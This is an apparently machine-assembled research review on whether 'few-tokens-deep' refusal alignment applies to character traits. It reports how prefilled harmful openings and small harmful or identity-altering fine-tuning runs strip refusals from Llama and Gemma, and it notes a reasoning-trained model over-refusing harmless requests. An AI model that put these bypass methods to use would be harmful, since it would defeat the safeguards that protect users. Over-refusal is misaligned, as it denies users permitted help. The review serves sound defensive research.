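# Whether token-depth findings from refusal training carry over to persona and character traits

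## What does it mean for trained behaviour to be only a few tokens deep?

A language model writes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Token depth is how far into a reply a round of training still changes what the model would say next. The idea comes from research on refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training a model to turn down harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens of its replies. Developers also train models to have traits, which are lasting tendencies in how they respond, such as warmth, candour or curiosity. The refusal finding does not by itself show that these traits are just as shallow.

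Findings about refusal may not carry over to character traits, because a refusal usually comes in the first few tokens of a reply, while traits can appear anywhere in it. When Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Warmth can show in a greeting, but also in how the fourth sentence gives a piece of bad news, and curiosity may appear only as a question at the very end.

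Refusal and character can appear in the same reply. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small Llama model to have different characters and asked each where to buy steroids. The original model declined in one short sentence. The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. All of them refused, but their characters showed in the wording, which can continue throughout the reply.

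*OSPD* (2026), a method for training models to play characters in dialogue, gives a rough measure of where character appears in a response. A student model learns from a teacher, and each token gets a low weight where the teacher is confident and a high weight where it is not. In role-play dialogue, 38% of tokens had weights below 0.3 and 42% had weights above 0.7. A hand check of 100 tokens from each group found specialist terms, catchphrases and value-laden expressions in the low-weight group, and greetings, discourse markers and fillers in the high-weight group. The weights track the teacher's confidence, and the characters have vocabularies of their own, so this is only indirect evidence about warmth in an assistant. Still, greetings, which tend to come first, were among the generic, high-weight tokens.

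### How a model writes, and what training changes

Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with a last factor for the decision to stop. Each token depends on all the tokens before it. It follows that training could change the probabilities for the first token only, leave every later factor in the formula alone, and still produce completely different replies. "Shallow" in this sense does not mean "small in effect".

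Alignment tuning turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a helpful and safe assistant. It has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Preference training uses comparisons between replies. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as fitting a reward model to human preferences and then optimising the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model before DPO.

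Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write out the objectives for supervised fine-tuning and DPO and show that the training signal in both breaks down into one term per token throughout the reply. Neither objective singles out the opening, so if training acts mostly there, something other than the form of the objective must explain it.

Character training uses the same tools for a different purpose. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes it as the part of a model's later training that shapes its personality, values and manner of responding. The result is a persona, the character the model speaks as, made up of many traits. The AI company Anthropic first added this step with its Claude 3 models, and its *Claude's Character* (2024) lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits it aimed for. *Claude's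 Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's current description of the character it wants, is a full document with a central role in training.

Maiya and colleagues began with models that had already been through alignment tuning, so comparing their finished models with a base model would measure both rounds of training together. Finding the depth of the character training alone requires comparing the model just before that training with the model just after.

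Prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's own reply, which the model must then continue. In a harmless example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer starts the answer with a disclaimer followed by "it would be green because". The same page recommends prefill for keeping a model in character during role-play. Researchers can use it to start a model on a reply it would rarely begin by itself and see how it continues. Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefill, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*.

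### Measuring the change at one position

To say where in a reply training has changed the probabilities, we need a number for how far apart two models are at one point in a text. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let P be the tuned model, Q the model before tuning, and h the text so far. The per-token KL divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a | h) × log [ P(a | h) / Q(a | h) ]

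where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two words, "Sorry" and "Sure". The tuned model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time, and the untuned model does so 20% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the untuned model began with "Sorry" 85% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.01. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the divergence in the first example to about 1.36.

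There is a simple relation between these numbers and the divergence over whole replies:

D(whole reply) = Σₜ E[ D( P(· | hₜ) ‖ Q(· | hₜ) ) ]

Here hₜ is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the reply, and E averages over the openings the tuned model would write up to that point. A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio of two such probabilities is a sum of logarithms, and averaging that sum gives the formula. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) sets out the algebra in full. Nobody can compute the left-hand side exactly for real models, because the number of possible replies is unlimited. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, estimate it by sampling replies from P, computing the exact divergence at each position, and adding the results.

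The average in that formula affects how much change is measured at each position. We can see this by adding a second token to the reply in the two-word example and assuming that the two models agree completely after "Sorry". After "Sure", the tuned model continues with "but" 60% of the time and "here" 40% of the time, against 10% and 90% for the untuned one. The divergence after "Sure" is then 0.75, but the tuned model writes "Sure" only one time in ten, so the second position contributes just 0.075 to the total of about 1.22. Nearly all the change is therefore at the first token when measured on replies the tuned model writes, though a fixed text that begins with "Sure" would also show a large change at the second.

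A plot of divergence against token position depends on whose text is used. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers written by a different, deliberately compromised model, rather than along the aligned model's own replies. This is the right way to find out what happens once a reply has gone wrong, but it doesn't show how the divergence over a whole reply is distributed in ordinary use. Anyone measuring a trait such as warmth faces the same choice, because divergence along cold, impersonal text measures something different from divergence along the warm model's own text.

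A second mistake is to consider the height of the curve but not its length, which matters a good deal for a behaviour that might be spread thinly over a reply. If the small divergence from above, about 0.01 per token, continues for 300 tokens, it adds up to around 3.3, nearly three times the 1.15 from the opening word. These numbers are invented, but they show that a curve can peak sharply at the start and still have most of its total elsewhere.

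The few tokens that training changes need not be the first ones. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. On contest problems, more than 83% of token positions hardly changed under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The changes were therefore sparse, but we can't tell from these percentages alone whether they came at the start of a solution.

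A more basic limit is that the measure also registers changes in probabilities that have nothing to do with character. A model that replaces "large" with "big" throughout will show a change without being any warmer. *As X, Do Y* (2026), which studies how personas and tasks combine in a prompt, calls token-level KL "useful but indirect" because a persona should also change what a model talks about. It therefore also counts words in the output that are typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer and "compassion" for a counsellor.

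### Four things that go by the name of depth

Researchers use "deep" and "shallow" for at least four properties of trained behaviour:

- **Position:** where in a reply training has changed the next-token probabilities.
- **Recovery:** whether the model returns to its trained behaviour after the reply or conversation has departed from it.
- **Survival across tasks:** whether the behaviour persists when the task, format or instructions change.
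- **Internal representation:** whether training has left a lasting mark on the model's internal states, beyond its effect on the words.

In this report, token depth means position. Lyu and colleagues formally define alignment as shallow if the aligned model's probabilities are close to those of the training data up to some position t₁, and close to the base model's beyond some later position t₂. The definition puts no upper limit on t₂, so whether a change is "a few tokens deep" is still a judgement about the shape of a curve.

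Writers easily switch to the other meanings of depth, sometimes within one paper. Qi and colleagues define shallow alignment by token position, but they call alignment deep when a model can recover from a harmful start. Maiya and colleagues describe two experiments under the heading "Depth of Character". In one they tell the model to drop any role-play, and in the other they let the original model write the first turn of a conversation before the trained model writes the second. The first tests whether the trained character survives and the second whether it recovers, but neither measures depth by token position.

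A model can answer in character almost every time while a measure of its internal states barely changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 question-and-answer examples for each of 15 personas, including Charles Darwin. When also given a prompt describing the persona, the models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time. The researchers then scored statements with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Scores for false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, rose by only 0.05. Character training with the method of Maiya and colleagues raised them by 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe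 may pick up something like coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models often fail to recover from a harmful prefill even though a probe can still detect the harmfulness in their internal states.

Results on recovery, survival and representation can count as evidence about token depth if an argument connects them to it. For recovery, the argument compares a trained model with its untrained predecessor. Suppose both are given the same forty tokens of out-of-character text, and the trained model returns to its trait more often. The two models then assign different probabilities to what follows. Because the total divergence is a sum over positions, at least one position after the fortieth must have a divergence above zero, so training reached past token forty. Recovery in the trained model alone would not show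 this, because the predecessor may already have shown the trait fairly strongly. Failure to recover doesn't show that training was shallow either, since a model could differ slightly from its predecessor at every late position and still never recover. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models often revert towards their baseline behaviour after someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation. That is recovery, but without a comparison to an earlier version of the model, it cannot show which round of training produced it.

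Survival across tasks is weaker evidence of token depth, because a model might refuse in English, French and verse through only its first few words each time. A probe that detects a trait late in a reply shows that the model's internal representations contain information about the trait at that point. To establish token depth, one would also need to show that training put the information there and that it changes which token comes next.

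## What did the refusal experiments find?

The claim that refusal training is only a few tokens deep comes from experiments that Qi and colleagues ran on two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each company had released both a base model and an aligned version, so the researchers could compare the two at every token position. They used 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They counted only replies that scored 5 as harmful, so a partly helpful reply that scored 4 counted as safe.

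On direct requests, the tuned models gave harmful replies about 2% of the time or less. They also refused in nearly the same words every time. Tuned Gemma was as predictable as tuned Llama, and opened 96.7% of its replies with the same phrase. The experiments tested how much of the models' safety depended on those first words.

### A refusal opening makes an untuned model look safe

Base Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell when its replies were prefilled with a refusal opening and the model wrote the rest. Two-word openings cut it to 16.4% and 14.4%, and the longest opening, a five-word apology and refusal, cut it to 2.1%. Base Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, depending on the opening.

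So a base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues. Training could make it much safer just by making refusal openings likely, without changing how the model predicts later tokens. The result doesn't show that training works this way, because a tuned model whose later predictions had also changed would look just as safe.

The direct evidence is the per-token KL divergence between each tuned model and its base, which Qi and colleagues measured along fixed harmful answers to the 330 instructions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model's next-token predictions are fairly close to the base model's.

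This conclusion holds for harmful text only. The tuned models' own refusals, one of which runs to 325 tokens, could show a different pattern.

### Replies that start out harmful

If training barely changes what follows a harmful opening, a tuned model should often comply once its reply starts without the usual refusal. To test this, the researchers prefilled tuned Llama's replies with the first tokens of the harmful answers. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful, both for this model and for a version with extra training in recovering from such openings.

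| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Tuned Llama | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The first five harmful tokens account for most of the rise in harmful replies, and the next 35 add only about 15 percentage points. This is consistent with refusal training mainly changing the first few tokens of a reply. But even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the replies fell short of the top harmfulness score. To tell whether refusal training contributed to this, we would need the base model's rate from the same starting tokens.

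A bad start can also happen by chance. Without any prefill, tuned Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 54.9% of the instructions when each was tried many times with varied sampling settings.

For the recovery training, Qi and colleagues trained tuned Llama further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training response was a refusal from the start, as in normal training. The other half of the time, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. The researchers mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve the rest of its behaviour. After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. Its win rate against an older model in a general test of answer quality fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

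This is strong evidence that depth depends on what the training examples contain. A model can learn to refuse 40 tokens into a reply, and a few hundred examples are enough to teach it. However, the test was very similar to the training, since all four prefill lengths in the table fall within the range used in training. Against an attack that works through the prompt instead of the reply, recovery training only reduced the attack's success rate from 36.5% to 18.4%.

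### Undoing refusal training

Qi and colleagues also tested how quickly further fine-tuning removes refusals. When they trained tuned Llama on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's errors on the new examples, and the updates they caused, were largest at the first few tokens. The divergence from the original tuned model, this time measured along the retrained model's own replies, was also largest there.

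Harmless training data had a weaker effect of the same kind. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Alignment tuning had made the model very likely to open its replies to ordinary requests with cheerful stock phrases. The summaries lacked these openings, so the first updates were again largest at the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates also disturb the refusal openings.

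If refusals depend on the first few tokens, then holding those tokens in place should protect them. The researchers tested this with a training objective that limits how far each position can move. It multiplies the usual update for a token by a weight, which we can write as

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original tuned model, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as normal. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely as it was under the original model, its updates shrink to 48% of their normal size at the first position, 2% at the next four, and 89% after that.

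With this limit, tuned Llama's rate after training on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after a full run of standard fine-tuning. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. The results depended heavily on where the limit applied. A weak limit at every position gave 86.2% for Llama. A strong limit at every position gave 0.5%, but it also stopped the model from learning new tasks. After training on school mathematics problems, the model solved 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% with standard fine-tuning and 37.4% with the limit mainly on the first five tokens.

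These results support the claim that the refusals that fine-tuning destroys depend mostly on the opening of the reply. They also show that a model can learn much in the rest of its reply while its first five tokens change little. Character training might therefore work at later positions, though none of these experiments tried to teach a trait.

Recovery training gave less protection against fine-tuning attacks. After standard fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate against the recovery-trained model still reached 55.2%. A model's ability to refuse late in a reply may therefore not survive further training.

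### The test closest to persona

In one experiment, Qi and colleagues retrained the model's identity with 100 examples they wrote, which taught it to describe itself as completely obedient and to begin its answers by agreeing. Standard fine-tuning on these examples raised tuned Llama's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 79.5%. With the limit on the first five tokens, the rate was 8.1%. Gemma's rates were 83.6% with standard fine-tuning and 9.1% with the limit.

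At first sight, this suggests that five tokens are enough to keep out a new persona. But the comparison between 79.5% and 8.1% changes two things at once. The run with the limit also had a warm-up, in which the size of the updates grows gradually over the first ten steps. The researchers reported all four combinations for Llama:

| Harmful replies after identity training | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
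| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Limit on the first five tokens | 69.6% | 8.1% |

The limit does little here without a warm-up. It takes effect only once the probabilities have moved, and the first few large updates can break the refusals before then. Comparing the two runs with a warm-up is fairer, and the difference is still large (44.8% versus 8.1%).

A more serious problem for studying character is that the training examples taught an opening as well as an identity. Limiting changes to the first five tokens directly blocks the agreeable opening, whether or not the model's description of itself changes. The researchers also measured only whether the model complied with harmful requests. A model that now called itself completely obedient in every conversation, but still began with a refusal when asked for something harmful, would have counted as safe. The experiment therefore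 shows that protecting the opening protects refusals from identity training, but not whether the new identity took hold in the rest of the reply.

### Does the pattern appear in newer models?

Similar curves appear in later Llama models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a base model by counting the tokens that the base model favours at each position, and found a declining pattern that matches the earlier divergence curves. The base model came from the next release, Llama 3.1, so some of the difference may be unrelated to alignment tuning. *SafeCOMM* (2025) examined three models after fine-tuning on telecommunications data. On harmful requests about telecoms, they differed from their unaligned base models mainly in the first few tokens. The telecoms training had weakened the models' safety, so these curves come from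 models whose refusal training was already damaged.

Other training methods give different results, even without any reasoning before the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed. They trained each model with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, either in random order or in three stages from easy to hard. In the staged version, each stage used the model from the previous stage as its reference model.

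To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe replies and calculated how much training had lowered each token's log probability. The average drop between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. In natural logarithms, a drop of 3.3 leaves a typical token with about one twenty-seventh of its earlier probability, so even standard DPO had a considerable effect well past the opening.

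The staged version had a larger effect than standard DPO at nearly every position. Its total effect over the reply was about three times as large, and its average effect between positions 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as large. These similar ratios suggest that staged training increased the effect throughout the reply and did little to shift it towards later tokens. The three models also recovered better when the researchers started their replies with harmful text, complying 15% to 29% of the time after staged training, compared with 34% to 60% after standard DPO.

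Standard DPO training made the tokens of particular unsafe replies far less likely deep into the text, yet the models still often went on to comply. Measuring those tokens' probabilities can therefore mislead. Lowering the probability of one harmful wording leaves many others available, and the measurement doesn't show where the lost probability went.

### Safety training that reasons first

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some recent methods train them to use it to judge whether a request is safe. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for assessing risk in their reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer harmless, making the two agree, and giving useful advice. The per-token divergence between the trained model and its predecessor stayed high throughout the response on safety data, but was very low on general data. This is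 the clearest published exception to the early-peak pattern, although Sun and colleagues describe the shape of the curves without giving values.

The response here includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A model that has learned to write a structured safety assessment will differ from its predecessor throughout that assessment, even if it then refuses in much the same words. High divergence at a late position is therefore good evidence that training changed the model's predictions there, but weaker evidence that it changed the answer a user reads.

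In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, and then the reply. They used reinforcement learning to reward the right decision or a safe reply at the end of a long conversation. Llama's average rate of safe replies across five tests rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with the instructions alone, and to 90.4% with one version of the training that rewarded the decision. The model also wrongly refused 20.4% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 10.0%.

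Ma and colleagues compared the model before and after this training, using the same instructions both times. The two versions diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. On this account, training shifted where the change was concentrated, from the first few words to the deliberation, and affected the reply itself much less.

However, every model was scored on the same fixed text, the original model's direct answer to the request, which contains no assessment or decision. The curve therefore shows how much the models differ at the positions where the assessment and decision would normally appear, when both models are given that direct answer instead.

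Their other tests avoid this problem. When the researchers replaced the decision with a refusal, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. A refusal opening had a similar effect on the base models of 2024. When the researchers replaced the decision with one to comply, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models were still much safer than the untrained ones. So the training had also changed what the models wrote after the decision.

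With the same training method, this protection lasted further into the reply in Llama than in Qwen. Ma and colleagues left the decision as a refusal, then started the reply with harmful text. The untrained models lost most of their safety within a few tokens. Trained Llama stayed fairly safe after short harmful starts and became gradually less safe as the starts grew longer. Trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version.

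A model that reasons before answering may still settle early on whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) cut off the reasoning of four open models at various points and sampled several final answers from each point. It measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 when every answer goes the same way and 1 when the answers split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, average disagreement was below 0.2 in every model. For a single request, 0.2 would mean a split of about 95 to 5. Turning the reasoning off left the majority verdict the same for 70% to 97% of requests.

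Ri and colleagues didn't compare the models with versions from before safety training, so these results show when the outcome becomes settled but not how deep in tokens the training reaches. A fifth of a long stretch of reasoning can also be far more than a few tokens. As in the earlier models, the early part of the text seems to largely determine whether the model will refuse.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and found that the three safest had built-in reasoning. But its tests of commercial models still found that letting users write the start of a model's reply is a safety risk.

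None of the divergence curves above comes from a leading commercial model. Calculating a curve requires the model's next-token probabilities from before and after safety training, which outside researchers can usually get only when the developer publishes both versions. They also can't run the simpler prefill test on models that don't support prefilling, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

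## Does alignment tuning change only the style of ordinary answers?

Most conversations with an assistant involve no harmful request, and the refusal experiments do not show what tuning does to an ordinary answer about recipes or renewable energy. One influential view, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that tuning changes little beyond style. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment tuning teaches it which of its learned formats to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a model.

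Zhou and colleagues tried this with 1,000 examples and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. They took 750 questions and answers from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and 50 tasks from an existing collection. They wrote the last 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the resulting model's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The model was less consistent on safety. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

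The experiment shows that a good pretrained model needs little tuning to become a passable assistant, but not where in a reply the tuning acts. The 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens, which is plenty for learning a style that lasts for a whole answer.

### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the changed positions directly. Their test has three steps:

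1. Give a question to the tuned model and record its answer, taking the most probable token each time.
2. At every position in that answer, give the base model the question and the answer so far, and compute its probabilities for the next token.
3. Find where the token that the tuned model actually wrote ranks in the base model's list.

A position is unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first for the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. In one example, the tuned model was answering a question about the creators of Superman and followed "two American comic book" with "artists". The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third at 13%, so the position is marginal.

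Across 1,000 test prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of the tuned model's tokens were among the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two of them tuned by imitation alone. They report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted (up to 8% in their conclusion). Words that carried an answer's facts were mostly at unshifted positions. Shifted tokens tended to be greetings, connecting words, list markers, and disclaimers.

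The difference between the models also shrank as the answer went on. The per-token KL divergence fell, and the probability the base model assigned to the tuned model's token rose to almost 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. The base model's top-ranked token differs from the token in the tuned model's answer at 22.3% of positions. Even the strictest category, at 6%, amounts to 18 tokens in a 300-token answer. Ranks also hide changes in probability. At the Superman position, the tuned model gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%, and the listed probabilities imply a divergence of about 0.44, which is large for a position classed as marginal. Tuning could also raise the probability of a kind word from 50% to 95% without the test detecting it, as long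 as that word was already the base model's top-ranked token.

Later work found similar proportions in models trained for reasoning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted after supervised fine-tuning, a broader change than reinforcement learning produced. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a base model and a reference model had the same top token at 93.1% of positions on the easiest problems and 90.8% on the hardest. Broad agreement between models is therefore a fairly stable finding, at least when measured this way.

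### Getting the style from a prompt

If tuning mostly selects a style, a prompt might select it too. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt for base models, called URIAL. It contains a general instruction to be helpful, respectful, and honest, followed by three example answers. The examples deal with a user who wants to torture a thieving friend, a detective questioning a suspect, and types of renewable energy. Each answer begins with a greeting. The one about the friend also includes "I'm sorry to hear that", and the other two end by inviting more questions.

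OpenAI's models then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. "Engagement" measured how natural and human the tone was, so it comes closest to measuring a trait.

| Llama-2-7B | Average | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 2.90 | 3.09 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.23 | 1.97 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.65 | 4.29 |
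| Tuned model | 4.47 | 4.70 | 5.00 |

With stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did better than tuning. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 when tuned, while Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 when tuned. People who compared the two Mistral versions directly saw no difference 71% of the time, and otherwise preferred URIAL by about two to one.

The jump in engagement from 3.23 to 4.65 is good evidence that a base model can already write in a friendly, attentive manner and needs only a prompt to do so. URIAL added the general instruction as well as restyling the examples, so the examples may not account for the whole increase. The jump is little evidence about token depth, however, because the three examples stay in the model's context for the whole reply and can influence its last sentence as much as its first. A tuned model has to produce the same manner without them,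 and the scores don't show whether its training does that through the opening alone or at every position.

### A few positions, but often late ones

Lin and colleagues found that tuning changes few positions and, separately, that it changes early positions most. Some of the most frequently shifted tokens still come late in an answer. "However" usually qualifies something already said, and "Remember" tends to open a closing reminder. Tuned models also often finish by encouraging the user to ask more questions.

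Averaging results by absolute token position can hide such late changes. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) warns that absolute positions mislead when answers differ in length, and instead divides each answer into 100 equal parts. Suppose training adds a greeting and a kind closing sentence to every reply. The greeting always starts at token 1, so a plot by absolute position would show a sharp peak there. The closing sentence might start at token 80 in one reply and token 310 in another, so the same plot would spread that change thinly over hundreds of positions. A plot by relative position would show both changes.

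Changes can also recur at the start of each sentence. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared the first 5% of the tokens in every sentence with the remaining 95%. They fine-tuned some models by updating all the weights and others with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, divergence from the base model was high at the start of sentences and then dropped sharply. With full fine-tuning, it was higher overall and more even across the sentence. Since these are averages over all the sentences in a reply, even the LoRA models differed from the base model well beyond the reply's opening. The same examples can evidently produce different patterns depending on which weights are trained, so fine-tuning doesn't have a single characteristic depth.

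Reasoning models depart further from the pattern in which disagreement peaks early in the reply. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the token test to answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using much smaller models for comparison. Against an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate of disagreement fell at first to about 0.2, then rose again and stayed near 0.3. Within each sentence, it dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens. Common points of disagreement were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", and "alternatively". When Li and colleagues compared an ordinary tuned model with its base, disagreement declined over the reply and was roughly even within sentences.

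Some of the gap could come from the difference in size between the models, because a small model may fail to predict a large one. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through similar reasoning training disagreed with the large one much less from the start, so the training seems to account for a good part of the gap. This matters for character because a habit of stopping to doubt oneself is closer to a trait than a refusal is. The habit shows in words that are individually trivial, and the training that instils it still makes a difference hundreds of tokens into a response. Li and colleagues studied mathematical and scientific problems, so we can only guess whether training for warmth or curiosity leaves a similar pattern.

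### Traits show partly in style

A finding that tuning mainly changes stylistic tokens is, if anything, evidence that it changes the places where traits appear, though readers sometimes take "only style" to mean that tuning leaves a model's character alone. Many of the tokens on Lin and colleagues' list are where one would look for warmth, such as "Thank", "glad", "sorry", and "Great" before "question". "However" and "must point out" can show candour, and a closing question can show curiosity.

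The overlap is only partial. A candid reply to someone with a weak business plan has to mention the weakness, and "however" doesn't help unless a real objection follows. A warm reply to a bereaved person may consist mostly of practical help in plain words, with one or two details that show attention to what they said. A token test would class most of this as content. It would probably also find these tokens unshifted, because the choice to raise an objection may come at a single token, and a base model can predict much of the rest of the sentence from there.

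One changed token can matter a great deal in mathematics too. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bakery bill that comes to $694. A base model modified to imitate a tuned model's style set out the working neatly but then wrote $894. The share of positions that training changes is therefore a poor measure of how much training changes the answer.

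### The base model sees an answer that already has the style

Lin and colleagues' design has a confound that matters for traits. At position 100, the base model is given the first 99 tokens of the tuned model's answer. If these begin with "Thank you for asking!" and continue in a friendly tone, the base model will probably keep that tone, because it was trained to continue text. Their predictions then match, though only the tuned model would have taken that tone unprompted. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model can answer fluently once it has a start such as "Thank you for asking! The".

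An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a sentence late in a reply can begin with or without a sympathetic phrase.

| Text so far | Tuned model, chance of sympathy | Base model, chance of sympathy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 65% | 60% | 0.005 |
| Cold | 40% | 5% | 0.56 |

Both rows use the same training and the same position in the reply. On warm text the divergence is close to zero, because the base model continues the tone of the preceding text. On cold text it is about a hundred times larger, because only the tuned model tends towards sympathy regardless of the preceding sentences. A researcher who measured only along the tuned model's own warm replies would conclude that training had almost no effect at this position.

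The curves for refusals and for ordinary answers therefore support different conclusions despite their similar shape. The harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used contained no refusal for the base model to imitate, so low divergence late in the answer means that the tuned model had little tendency left to refuse. When divergence is low late in a friendly answer, the tuned model may still have a strong tendency to be friendly. The choice of text also affects the size of the gap between the models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* found more tokens that the base model favoured on harmful requests with a supplied opening than on ordinary instructions, both early and late in the reply.

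The models in Lin and colleagues' test also received different instructions. The tuned Llama had its usual system prompt, which told it to be helpful, respectful, and positive, while the base model had only the question under a plain heading. The missing instructions may therefore explain some of the disagreement at the start. As the answer goes on, its text reveals those instructions, which would narrow the gap even if training had changed every position equally.

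*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect the curve to fall. The paper measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. This usually declined as a reply got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then declined again as the model continued. The decline occurred in both base and tuned models, though tuned models had lower values throughout, by a factor of about 2 to 5.

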